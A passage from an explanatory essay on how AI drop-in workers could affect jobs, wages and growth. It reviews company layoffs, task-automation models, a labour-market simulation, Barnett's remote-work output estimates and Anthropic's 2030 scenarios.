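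The experience with offshoring is a strong reason not to treat a count of vulnerable jobs as a forecast for the next ten years. It is weaker evidence about how quickly employers could replace workers once a true drop-in worker exists. An offshore supplier had to recruit and train each additional clerk, manage across time zones and pay wages that rose as the industry grew. An AI company with enough chips can start another copy of its AI worker in minutes, and each copy begins with everything the previous one was taught.

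### Companies that said they replaced staff

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer-service agents. In its first month the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the total. Klarna had also stopped most hiring, and its own workforce fell from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later.

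In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach a person. But it kept its AI assistant, and in November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents.

Klarna had reasons besides AI to shrink its staff. It laid off about 10% of its employees in May 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and its valuation fell that year from $45.6 billion to $6.7 billion. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which it did in September 2025, and investors like companies that grow without hiring.

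Around the same time, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the business-software company had cut its customer-support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 with the help of AI agents. The company said the agents had reduced the number of support cases, that it no longer needed to fill many vacancies, and that it had moved hundreds of people into sales and other departments. The reduction of about 4,000 posts therefore involved fewer than 4,000 dismissals. Salesforce also sells these agents, so the announcement promoted its own product.

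The payments company Block made the largest cut relative to its size. In February 2026 its co-founder Jack Dorsey announced that it would cut its workforce from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000. He said AI tools had changed how many people a company needs. But Block's workforce had more than tripled between 2019 and 2022, and Dorsey acknowledged it had hired too many during the pandemic. The share price jumped after the announcement, which gives other executives a reason to offer the same explanation.

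The Klarna and Salesforce cases are better evidence of replacement than Block's cut, because both companies could count the customer support conversations that AI handled. But both cases cover only customer support, where many requests are short and similar, and both companies built the AI into their operations instead of dropping it in as a worker. Block's cut shows how fast a determined employer can act, but little about how much of the work AI took over.

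### How many employers use AI

In an international survey of executives, 78% of firms used AI (revised National Bureau of Economic Research working paper 34836, summarised by Orrell (2026) in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*). The executives reported that AI had almost no net effect on employment over the previous three years. They thought it had added 0.2 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, and expected it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three.

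Those expectations are hard to reconcile with mass replacement. If firms produced the same output with 10% fewer workers after three years, productivity would rise by about 3.6% a year, six times what the executives expect from AI. The executives could be wrong, particularly if Trammell or Demirer and colleagues are right that small effects precede large ones. More than 40% of the firms expected AI to change their employment; some expected to employ more people and others fewer.

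Spending also suggests that most firms are buying tools for their staff. The American executives in the survey expected to spend about $2,000 per employee on AI this year, which is about 4% of an accounts clerk's pay.

Other surveys find lower adoption. Orrell cites World Bank figures showing that 42.7% of US firms and 23.4% of formal Indian firms use some form of AI, and the gap is wider for advanced uses. All these figures count a firm that uses a chatbot to draft letters the same as one that has automated its accounts department, so they are weak evidence about replacement.

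*Economic impact of AI*, from Epoch AI, lists a survey of 1,106 employed American adults in which one in five said that AI now does work they once handed to a colleague or contractor. The colleague may have moved on to other work. Contractors are more exposed, because a firm can stop sending them work without reducing its own headcount. Outside companies employed most of the agents whose work Klarna's assistant took over, so an executive asked about Klarna's own workforce could truthfully have left them out.

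## If AI can do the work, do the jobs disappear?

Employment in an occupation can grow while AI takes over most of its tasks, if lower prices attract enough new customers and people still do the remaining tasks. Once AI does all of the work for less than a person costs, new customers no longer create jobs in that occupation, because AI serves them too.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had warned of heavy white-collar job losses, but in May 2026 he sounded more hopeful. If AI automates 90% of a job, he said, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". The economist Joshua Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026), pointed out that the remaining work could be enough to keep everyone employed, or it could be too little. Lawyers who no longer review routine documents might give better advice and win more clients, or they might run short of work, so that fewer were needed.

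Four things can keep people employed after AI takes over some of their tasks. Cheaper output can raise demand, the tasks left to people can become more valuable, new kinds of work can appear, and displaced workers can move to other occupations.

### How demand changes the outcome

Suppose AI does half the work of bookkeeping at almost no cost. If labour was the only expense and competition forces firms to pass the whole saving on to customers, the price halves. Each set of accounts now takes half as much of a clerk's time, so the number of clerks depends on how many more sets customers buy.

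The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. Suppose AI halves both the work needed per unit and the price. If the elasticity has a constant value ε, purchases rise to 2^ε times their former level and employment becomes ½ × 2^ε times its former level. Employment is then about 71% of its former level when the elasticity is 0.5, 100% when it is 1 and 141% when it is 1.5.

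More generally, if AI does a share s of the work at no cost, and s is less than 1, employment is multiplied by (1 − s)^(1 − ε). The table shows results from this formula, along with the case of full automation.

| Share of the work AI does | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 100% | 141% |
| 90% | 32% | 100% | 316% |
| 99% | 10% | 100% | 1,000% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

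With a demand elasticity of 1.5, employment grows tenfold as AI takes over 99% of the work, then falls to zero when AI takes over the last 1%. Employment can grow while each new customer still brings a little work for a person, but once AI does all the work, additional customers create no jobs. Office computers have mostly automated only part of the work, so their history is a poor guide to what happens at that last step.

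The largest figures in the table are unrealistic. A tenfold rise in employment at 99% automation would require customers to buy a thousand times as much bookkeeping, but a firm needs only one set of accounts, however cheap they become. Elasticity would fall as firms got all the bookkeeping they needed, so employment would probably start shrinking well before AI could do everything.

Whether the jobs disappear also depends on wages. If an AI clerk cost $10,000 a year, a person could keep the job by working for less, though few people in a rich country would.

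Some supervision may remain. Suppose reviewing the AI's output takes a person 5% of the time the work used to take. If the AI were free, the same formula would apply, and employment could still rise with elastic demand. If the AI instead costs a fifth of the old price, the new price is 25% of the old one, and employment falls to 10%, 20% or 40% of its former level at elasticities of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The price can't fall below the cost of the AI, so demand can't grow enough to make up for the lost hours. With a little supervision, employment therefore still falls by a large amount, though not to zero, unless the AI is far cheaper than the person who reviews its work.

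An AI that met only the loose definition might not displace anyone, because it could need constant review or cost more than a clerk. One that met the strict definition would eliminate clerks' jobs at current wages. There might even be more jobs for the clerks' managers, if cheap bookkeeping led companies to do more of it.

### When one bad task spoils the job

The tasks AI can't do may become more valuable because people have more time for them. In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Gans and Avi Goldfarb model jobs in which every task has to go well. They took the idea from a 1993 theory by the economist Michael Kremer, who named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

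The economist Alex Imas works through the model's assumptions in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*. The value of a worker's output equals the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together, and the quality of each task the worker does is proportional to the time spent on it. A machine does a task at a fixed quality θ, and the worker divides the saved time among the remaining tasks.

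For example, suppose an accounts clerk spends two hours a day on each of four tasks: recording invoices, matching payments, chasing late payers and settling disputes. The day's output is the product of the quality of the four tasks. Each starts at 1, so output is also 1. If AI takes over the first two tasks and does each at quality θ, the clerk has four hours for each of the others and does them twice as well. Output becomes θ² × 4, which is more than before if θ is above 0.5, meaning that the AI is more than half as good as the clerk was at the tasks it takes over.

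If AI takes over k of a job's n tasks, output rises when θ, the AI's quality relative to the worker's before automation, exceeds ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k). For the four-task clerk, the threshold is 0.42 for one task, 0.5 for two and 0.63 for three. To take over all four without lowering output, AI has to be as good as the clerk was.

The assumption that twice the time gives twice the quality is optimistic. A clerk may handle a dispute better with an extra hour, but a fifth hour will hardly help. The example also doesn't show how many clerks the firm will need, which still depends on demand. Imas notes that if each worker can make ten times as much and customers don't buy more, the firm can dismiss nine workers in ten.

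Imas also argues that employers have the strongest reason to automate the last task in a job. Suppose automating any one task costs a firm $10 million. The firm must keep paying its workers if they still have 19 other tasks to do, but it saves their entire wages if that task was the only one left. A commenter on the article inferred that workers in jobs like these might become more and more valuable until employers suddenly no longer needed them.

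Imas therefore worries more about lorry drivers, whose work is mostly one task, than about management consultants, who do seven or eight. Among remote jobs, data entry is closer to lorry driving. But the protection that comes from having many tasks depends on the firm having to pay to automate each one separately. A drop-in worker would automate them all at once with no special setup, so having eight tasks would protect the consultant little more than having one. The consultant would still be protected if AI could do only seven of the eight.

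Imas cites radiology as an example of the benefits of partial automation, since radiologists still have jobs even though US regulators have approved more than 870 AI tools for the field. That fits the theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the tools are still too limited to replace a radiologist. Gans and Goldfarb show why adding up the tasks AI can do is a poor way to forecast job losses, but they don't show that AI will remain unable to do the other tasks.

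### Weak links elsewhere in the economy

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply similar reasoning to whole industries. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti treat tasks as "weak links", meaning that a shortage of one limits total output however much there is of the others. In their model the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1. For equally important tasks producing amounts Y₁, Y₂ and so on, total output is

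Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1)).

When σ is 0.5, this simplifies to 1 divided by the sum of 1/Yᵢ. Two tasks that produce 10 units each give a total output of 5. If machines raise the first task to 1,000 units, total output rises to only 9.9, and it can't exceed 10 however much the first task produces. The second task's share of income rises from 50% to 99%. If the same number of people still do that task, their pay rises sharply.

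Jones and Tonetti offer evidence that weak links matter. They estimate that if US businesses had stopped automating further tasks in 1950 but had kept improving their machines, the country would have lost about 87% of its growth in total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) between 1950 and 2023. Better machines helped mainly because businesses used them for more tasks. The estimate is uncertain because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to identify which tasks businesses had automated each year, a measurement they call "heroic".

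Weak links protect people whose work is scarce, but these may not be the people AI displaces. If AI becomes a drop-in accounts clerk but can do nothing else, bookkeeping becomes abundant and clerks lose their jobs. Electricians, nurses and lawyers may gain, because their work is then relatively scarce. *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) similarly found that automating some steps of a single complex task raises demand for human work on the others, while automating all of them lowers it.

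If AI crossed the strict threshold, most remote occupations would stop being weak links at about the same time. The main weak links left would be in-person work and any remote jobs that AI still could not do. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) suggests that one could be deciding which calculations to do, since people still make that choice even though computers do the calculations at great speed. Epoch AI's tests of models on its own staff's work support this for now, since the models failed mainly through poor judgement. But a system that still needed a person to tell it what to work on would not meet the strict definition in jobs where professionals decide that for themselves.

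### Which tasks disappear first

Computers took over much of the routine work of both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, with opposite results. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of accounting clerks in the United States fell by 32% while their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of inventory clerks rose by 175% while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

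Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, attribute the difference to the kind of work software left. It took over the easier parts of the accounting clerk's job, such as basic bookkeeping, and left the problem-solving. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so the clerks who could do it earned more. For inventory clerks, software took over the harder parts, such as computing prices, and left counting and stocking, which more people could do, so competition held wages down.

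Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 occupations, estimating the expertise each task required by how specialised the wording of its official description was. Where automation and new tasks raised the expertise an occupation required, wages tended to rise and employment to fall. In a later essay, *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), they put the wage gain at 18% for an increase of one standard deviation in required expertise.

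Travel agents fit the same pattern. *The task is not the job*, an article in the newsletter Silicon Continent, reports that online booking helped cut their employment to more than 60% below its peak around 2000. The remaining agents moved into planning and luxury travel, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025.

Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen for another reason. Each clerk may have become so productive that fewer were needed to do all the bookkeeping customers wanted. Their model rules this out by assuming that the elasticity of demand is above 1. If it is below 1, AI that makes clerks more productive will reduce their number even if it doesn't change the expertise they need.

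The model also assumes that every occupation includes some simple tasks that no machine can take over. That was reasonable for the period studied, but a drop-in worker would by definition do those tasks too. The theory is therefore most useful before an occupation reaches either threshold. It predicts, for instance, that AI will raise senior programmers' pay by taking over their routine coding, and lower junior programmers' pay because routine coding is the most expert work they do. Rising pay also doesn't show that an occupation is safe, because the more clerks are paid, the more employers gain from a system that can do the whole job.

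### A labour market with AI applicants

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a labour market in which AI systems apply for whole jobs alongside people. The simulation has 300 human workers and 25 firms, each starting with eight positions. People take time to find openings, while every AI without a job applies to five firms each period. Firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant and prefer the person if the cost is the same. They can also replace an employee with an AI when the savings over 12 periods exceed the cost of dismissal.

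The arrival of AI raised unemployment by 4.1 percentage points when AI cost 70% of a human wage, and by 9.2 points when it cost the same as a person.

| | AI costs 70% of the wage | AI costs the same as a person |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in unemployment | 4.1 points | 9.2 points |
| Fewer people in work | 12.2 | 27.7 |
| People dismissed per run | about 22 | 0 |
| Positions offered by firms | 312 | 277 |

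Cheaper AI leads to more dismissals, but it also makes expansion profitable, and people get some of the new positions. About 94% of those dismissed found work again at some point. AI that costs as much as a person gives firms much less reason to expand, yet it still fills many of the openings, because it applies in every period and never turns down a job to wait for better pay. The number of applications barely affects this result. At equal cost, unemployment still rose by 8.5 percentage points when each AI applied to only one firm per period.

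These results assume an elasticity of demand of 2. When AI cost 70% of the wage, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5 and by only 0.7 at an elasticity of 4. In a separate run where firms could not change their number of positions, unemployment rose by 23.7 percentage points.

Fofanah says that the simulation shows a mechanism and does not estimate effects in real markets. Wages in the model are fixed, so people can't compete by accepting less. Even without AI, firms offer an average of only about 250 positions for 300 people. The model requires an elasticity above 1, which excludes the markets where automation would reduce employment most. Fofanah also tested only AI costing between 70% and 100% of a person's wage, so the results do not show that cheaper AI is always better for workers.

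The simulation is consistent with the finding that employment falls to zero when AI does everything. In the run with cheap AI, the AI share of employment rose steadily but reached only about 35% by the end, so the displacement may not have been complete. The more useful lesson for employers' current plans is that AI can displace people without any layoffs.

### Jobs that might stay human

Some customers pay for the person as well as the result. Silicon Continent reports that Imas expects people to spend more on teaching, care, hospitality, craft and live performance as AI makes other things cheaper. In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, the extra value people placed on an exclusive good fell by half when a machine had made it.

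People who value exclusive, handmade things probably don't care whether a person prepared their accounts. Most of the jobs on Imas's list, such as nurse, personal chef and childcare worker, also require someone to be there in person. These jobs might absorb displaced remote workers, but customers' preference for human work would save few remote jobs. Therapists and tutors who work by video are possible exceptions, though their clients might need assurance that the person on the screen was real.

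The economist Pascual Restrepo doubts that people would keep this preference if the machine were much better. In *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) imagines an AI therapist that is as good as the world's best, always available and knows the patient perfectly. He also asks whether parents would refuse better medical care for a sick child because it lacked a human touch. The thought experiment is persuasive for medicine, where results matter most, but less so for a concert, where the performer is part of what the audience pays for.

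Law and trust protect a different set of jobs. Silicon Continent notes that official projections show the number of accounting clerks falling but the number of accountants and auditors growing by 5% by 2034. An accountant interprets tax law for a particular client, signs audits that banks rely on and is legally responsible for them. These duties protect the people who sign the work more than those who prepare it.

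Managers also settle conflicts that no contract covers. If an electrician and a plumber both need the same wall on the same day, someone with authority has to decide who waits, and others accept the decision partly because they can hold that person responsible. Silicon Continent argues that AI can't take over this role until courts, registries and professional bodies can hold it accountable. This barrier could remain even if AI gave better advice than the manager. It might not protect many jobs, though, since one person could have that authority over the work of a hundred AI systems.

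The newsletter also describes a large customer-service company in Hangzhou that still needed human agents after two years of using its own AI model. People were better at recognising what customers left unsaid, and passing conversations back and forth between AI and people would have cost too much. Unlike legal responsibility, this is a limit on what the AI can do. A true drop-in worker would pick up on what customers left unsaid, so the company would have little reason to keep the human agents.

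### Where displaced workers would go

Past technology created a great deal of new work. About 60% of US employment in 2018 was in specialities that did not exist in 1940, according to Autor and Thompson. They warn that new work usually goes to people other than those whose skills have lost value, and that during the Industrial Revolution working-class living standards took five decades to begin to rise.

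New tasks raise demand for workers only if people do them better or more cheaply than machines. Web design became a job because of computers, but no computer could do it at the time. If a new remote job appeared after AI had crossed the strict threshold, an AI might learn it from the same onboarding as a human recruit. Displaced workers would then have to rely mainly on in-person work, or on jobs where the law requires a human or people prefer one.

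Clerks may find that move especially hard. In their introduction to *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek report Manning and Aguirre's estimate that 7.2 million American workers are both highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt. Most of them are in clerical and administrative jobs. Many other exposed workers are well placed to adapt. If many clerks moved into jobs that need little training, they would probably push down wages in those jobs, as new entrants did among inventory clerks.

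Restrepo analyses a more extreme case, in which AI can do every kind of work, including physical work through machines, and computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes "bottleneck" work that economic growth requires, such as producing food and energy, from "supplementary" work that it doesn't, such as arts and crafts. In this case, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because the computing power is worth more elsewhere.

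People still earn wages in this economy, but the cost of computing limits how much they earn. If AI could do a clerk's work with computing power worth $10,000 a year, no employer would pay the clerk more than that. If the clerk could also do work that would take $40,000 of computing power a year, the limit would be $40,000. The limit also applies to supplementary work, because employers would automate it if people charged more than the computing would cost.

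How wages reach that limit depends on what is holding automation back. Wages change smoothly if scarce computing power makes employers automate gradually, but they can change suddenly if computing power is plentiful and each new ability spreads at once. In the second case, a worker's pay drops when AI becomes able to do the last task that only people with that worker's skills could do. A drop-in worker that arrived when computing power was plentiful would cause a similar drop in remote workers' pay. But the strict definition doesn't cover physical work, so people who worked in person could become scarcer and better paid.

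Restrepo also proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Suppose a few workers set up a zone without AI and worked as they used to. They would produce as much as before, so in a competitive economy that uses its resources efficiently, the wages they gave up by leaving must have been at least that high. If land and energy are scarce too, the zone would have to compete for them with a much richer AI economy, and wages could fall. Restrepo thinks this danger is limited because AI would also help to expand the supply of both. Even if he is right, the result applies to workers' total income, and a particular clerk could still lose most of theirs.

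Workers' share of national income, about 60% in rich economies today, would fall towards zero in any case. If total wages doubled while output grew a hundredfold, the share would fall to 1.2%, and most of the rest would go to the owners of computing power.

It is hard to say how far off this is. According to figures Restrepo cites, the world's computers could currently match only about 1,000 to 100,000 human brains. Epoch AI estimates that there could be 30 to 60 million copies of Claude Fable 5 by the end of 2027, which suggests that useful work may need far less computing power than a human brain has. However, the model can't yet do most whole jobs.

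Workers as a whole could be doing badly even if the remaining jobs paid well. In the model in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), average pay in the jobs people still do can hold steady or rise while total labour income collapses, because so few of those jobs are left.

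## What do economic models predict for jobs, wages and growth?

Estimates of how much AI will add to economic output range from about 1% over ten years to more than tenfold. They differ mostly because economists make different assumptions about how much work AI will do and whether the tasks left to people will limit the gains from the rest. Economists at Anthropic have produced the most detailed estimates for jobs. In their scenarios, US unemployment at the start of 2030 ranges from 3.9% to 11.9%.

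### Farming, textiles and the elasticity of substitution

In the same essay for Epoch AI, Barnett counted the tasks that people can do remotely, then asked how much the economy would grow if AI did all of them. He began with two industries that machines transformed.

In many pre-industrial societies, farming made up most of the economy. Machines made food much cheaper, but people didn't eat much more of it, and farming is now only 1% to 2% of US GDP. Further improvements in farming therefore add little to total output. During the Industrial Revolution, by contrast, power looms and spinning machines made British cloth cheaper, and buyers wanted so much more of it that textiles became a key part of the economy. Much of that cloth was exported, so domestic demand explains only part of the industry's growth.

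The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures the difference. If remote work becomes 1% cheaper relative to in-person work, employers use σ% more of it relative to in-person work. When σ is 0.5, they use only 0.5% more, so remote work's share of their spending falls, as farming's did. When σ is 2, they use 2% more and its share rises, as happened with textiles.

### Barnett's estimate by hand

Barnett used a standard production function, which is a formula that turns amounts of labour into output:

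Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

Here Y is output, R is remote labour, N is in-person labour, A is the level of technology and α is the weight of remote work. If Y, R and N are measured as multiples of their starting levels, A is 1 and α is 0.34, the share of tasks that GPT-4o labelled remote.

Suppose AI multiplies remote labour by 100. Barnett assumed that about half of the displaced remote workers would move to in-person work. The in-person workforce would then grow from 66% of all workers to 83%, or to 1.26 times its former size.

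At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 1/(0.34/100 + 0.66/1.26) = 1/(0.003 + 0.524) ≈ 1.9.

Output roughly doubles. More remote work would then add almost nothing, since even an infinite amount would bring output to only about 1.9 times its starting level. In-person work is now the limit, so much of the gain depends on displaced workers moving into it. If none of them moved, output would rise to only 1.5 times its starting level.

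At an elasticity of 10, ρ is 0.9. Since 100 raised to the power 0.9 is about 63, a hundredfold increase in remote labour makes the remote term 0.34 × 63 ≈ 21.5, while the in-person term is only about 0.8. Raising their sum, 22.3, to the power 1/0.9 gives about 31, well above the tenfold growth that Barnett considered probable. The table shows the results for elasticities in between, and for a much smaller increase in remote labour.

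| Elasticity of substitution | Output if remote labour grows 5-fold | Output if it grows 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 1.9 times |
| 1 | 2.0 times | 5.6 times |
| 2 | 2.3 times | 17 times |
| 4 | 2.4 times | 26 times |
| 10 | 2.5 times | 31 times |

The elasticity matters a great deal when AI labour is practically unlimited, and much less before then. Barnett's hundredfold increase would take billions of digital workers. He estimated that ten billion would need the equivalent of about 250 million Nvidia H100 chips and might be possible in the early 2030s. The 30 to 60 million copies of Claude Fable 5 that Epoch AI estimates by the end of 2027 would multiply US remote labour only about three to six times, even if every copy worked for American employers and could do every remote job.

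Barnett did not calculate wages, but the same formula implies them if each kind of labour earns what an extra worker adds to output. If remote labour increases a hundredfold and the elasticity is 0.5, in-person pay rises 2.3-fold, pay for remote work falls by more than 99.9%, and remote work's share of income drops from 34% to under 1%. If the elasticity is 10, in-person pay rises by 38%, pay for remote work falls by 11%, and remote work's share of income rises to 96%, though nearly all of that share goes to whoever owns the AI. Remote workers could then keep their old jobs for slightly less money, so the assumption of mass displacement fits the low-growth case, where the elasticity is 0.5, much better than the one Barnett preferred.

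### What the pandemic can tell us

Barnett considered an elasticity of 0.5 too pessimistic, mainly because of what happened in 2020. Roughly a third of US workers switched to remote work, yet GDP fell by only about 9% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Some of that fall came from millions of people who stopped working. Barnett argued that the economy should have shrunk far more if remote work were a poor substitute for in-person work. Fitting the production function to the data gave an elasticity of 12.9, though he advised readers to take the exact value with "a huge grain of salt".

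In this argument, an accountant who started working from home counts as in-person labour that became remote labour. But the accountant did the same work in both places, while most nurses and warehouse staff kept going in. The episode is good evidence that many office tasks could already be done remotely. The elasticity in the formula, however, measures whether extra accountants can make up for a shortage of nurses, and the episode is poor evidence about that.

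Barnett acknowledged this other reading and replied that it leads to the same conclusion, because a larger remote share gives AI more work to take over. Output would still rise under this reading, but by much less. If 60% of work were remote and the elasticity were 0.5, with the other assumptions unchanged, output would rise about 4.3-fold rather than 31-fold. The GDP figures are also doubtful, since they may not have captured the lower quality of some remote services.

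His other evidence is a review of 682 estimates of how easily skilled and unskilled workers can replace each other. Most were between 1 and 3, and the review's correction for publication bias suggested a true value closer to 4. But skill is an imperfect stand-in for remote work. Some highly skilled workers, such as surgeons, have to be in the room, while some without degrees, such as call-centre agents, can work entirely by phone. The figure of 0.5 is also indirect, since it comes from studies of how people divide their spending between food and everything else.

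No one has directly measured the elasticity of substitution between remote and in-person work. Barnett's method therefore supports a wide range, from about two to thirty times today's output once AI labour is abundant, and doesn't estimate when that would happen.

### How Anthropic's scenarios work

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek and colleagues, covers a much shorter period, up to the start of 2030. Unlike Barnett's calculation, it includes the time displaced workers spend looking for new jobs.

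In the model, each task consists of many instances. For example, reviewing contracts is a task, and each contract review is an instance. Employers assign each instance to labour or capital (including AI), whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between instances is 0.5, so the work that people still do limits total output.

Five inputs describe AI:

- Reach is the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, weighted by the wages paid for them. All of these tasks are in the "cognitive" occupations.
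- Use is the share of instances of those tasks that people or firms actually do with AI.
- The productivity gain is how much more output AI allows on each of those instances for the same cost.
- The automation share is the proportion of those instances that AI does in a person's place, as opposed to helping the person.
- New tasks are the tasks for people that appear for every task AI automates.

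| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Tasks done with AI (reach × use) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Automation share | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, 14% for reach and 10% for use, which together imply that people do about 1.4% of tasks with AI. The reach estimate comes from Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. The use estimate is a judgement based on Census Bureau surveys, which found that 18% of firms used AI in late 2025. Korinek and colleagues chose a figure below 18% because firms that use AI do so for only some of their work. The 2030 values are assumptions to which the researchers attach no probabilities.

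In the substantial scenario, productivity rises by about 3%, which is labour's 60% share of income multiplied by the 12% of tasks done with AI and by a gain of 0.45 (57% expressed as a logarithm). GDP rises more, by 8.3%, largely because firms also invest in more capital.

The same inputs determine how many people have to change occupation. In the substantial scenario, AI automates three-quarters of the 12%, or 9% of all tasks, and new tasks replace a quarter of those, leaving people with 6.75% fewer tasks. AI also helps people do other tasks faster, which frees a little more labour. As workers move to the remaining tasks, employment outside the cognitive occupations has to rise by roughly 7.4%. Because fewer people work outside the cognitive occupations than in them, the cognitive occupations lose about 4.5% of their workers.

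These workers can't all move at once. Each month, employers in cognitive occupations leave some vacancies unfilled and lay off staff they no longer need, while employers elsewhere advertise only some of the extra jobs they will eventually want to fill. Displaced workers look for jobs in both groups, but less effectively outside their own. Between 2010 and 2019, about one in seven unemployed people who found work changed groups, which implies that searching in the other group was 17% as effective as searching in their own. The modest scenario keeps that figure, while the substantial and extreme scenarios lower it to 8% and 4%, on the reasoning that moving is harder when many people try at once.

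Wages in the model also adjust slowly. Each year, pay for cognitive work closes only half of the gap to the level at which firms would employ everyone, so firms lay off some of the people they would have kept at lower pay. If firms cut pay to that level immediately, there would be little extra unemployment.

### Three versions of 2030

The table shows Korinek and colleagues' results for the start of 2030. They compare GDP and wages with those in an economy without AI, where wages would have grown by a little under 2% a year.

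| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
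| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the modest scenario, AI brings ten months' worth of ordinary growth over four years, and few people would notice any effect on jobs. In the substantial scenario, growth is faster than in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom, when the economy grew 4.7%. The effect on jobs is less dramatic. According to Anthropic, about 25 of every 1,000 workers leave cognitive occupations, and by 2030, 18 of those 25 have found work in other occupations and seven have not.

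In the extreme scenario, unemployment exceeds the peak of just under 10% that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, so practically all the extra output goes to the owners of capital. Cognitive workers as a group earn 31% less. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would make up that loss and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. They add that workers displaced in the past mostly did not receive such transfers.

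The model starts with a labour share of 60%, a conventional figure. The official measure is lower and fell to a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*. So the model's predicted changes in the labour share are more useful than its predicted levels.

The predictions for wages and jobs also depend on how fast wages adjust, which is hard to measure. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjusted instantly, cognitive workers' pay would be 42% lower than without AI, but only 2.6% of them would be unemployed. If wages took about seven years to adjust halfway, their pay would be 2.8% higher than without AI, but 24% of them would be unemployed.

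The other number is how much the supply of capital, such as data centres, grows when returns rise. The main results assume that a 1% rise in the price of using capital increases its supply by 3%. If supply grew by only 1%, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9.2% lower than without AI instead of 9.7% higher, because the owners of scarce capital would collect more of the gains. If firms could get all the capital they wanted at today's price, the average wage would be 30% higher.

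### What makes the extreme scenario extreme

After counting new tasks, people lose 1% of all tasks to AI in the modest scenario, 6.75% in the substantial one and 27% in the extreme one. The extreme figure is four times the substantial one mainly because AI's reach and use are both much higher, which multiplies the total by 2.5. Greater automation and the absence of new tasks multiply it by another 1.6. The larger productivity gain raises GDP a lot but hardly changes the number of people who have to move to other work. Unemployment stays high because it is hard for them to change occupation.

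Anthropic thinks this scenario would probably require self-improving AI and rapid adoption. AI's share of the economy's tasks would have to grow about twentyfold in three and a half years.

The extreme scenario is the closest of the three to a drop-in remote worker in the strict sense. AI replaces people in 90% of the tasks it is used for, and people gain no new tasks, as one would expect if AI could also learn new remote jobs. The share of tasks done with AI, 30%, is also close to the 34% that Barnett counted as remote, although he did not weight tasks by wages.

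The fit isn't perfect, because reach and use both rise along smooth curves, so the scenario can't show the sudden jump that Aschenbrenner expected once AI needed no special setup. A drop-in worker in the loose sense is also compatible with any of the scenarios, including the modest one, because it might do the work of only one occupation, at a price few employers would pay.

Workers could do badly even if AI is not transformative. Korinek and colleagues combined the substantial scenario's assumptions about AI's reach, use and productivity gain with the extreme scenario's assumptions about automation, new tasks and finding work. They also assumed that capital would expand slowly. GDP was 7.2% higher than without AI, but total labour income fell by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP. Compensating cognitive workers would have taken 84% of the gains.

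### Limits and objections

Eighteen economists outside the project commented on a draft. Several said that AI might raise returns to capital, and several said that wages in exposed occupations might diverge from wages elsewhere. Anthropic added both effects to the model. It agreed that many of the other criticisms described real limitations and said it planned to address many of them in later versions.

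One of the most serious limitations is that job losses in the model don't reduce consumer demand. In reality, an unemployed accounts clerk spends less, and a waiter or a builder can lose their job as a result. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't produce this spiral. Its unemployment estimate for the extreme scenario could therefore be too low, unless the government replaced much of the lost income. The model also leaves out the extra demand from building data centres, which would support employment while construction lasts.

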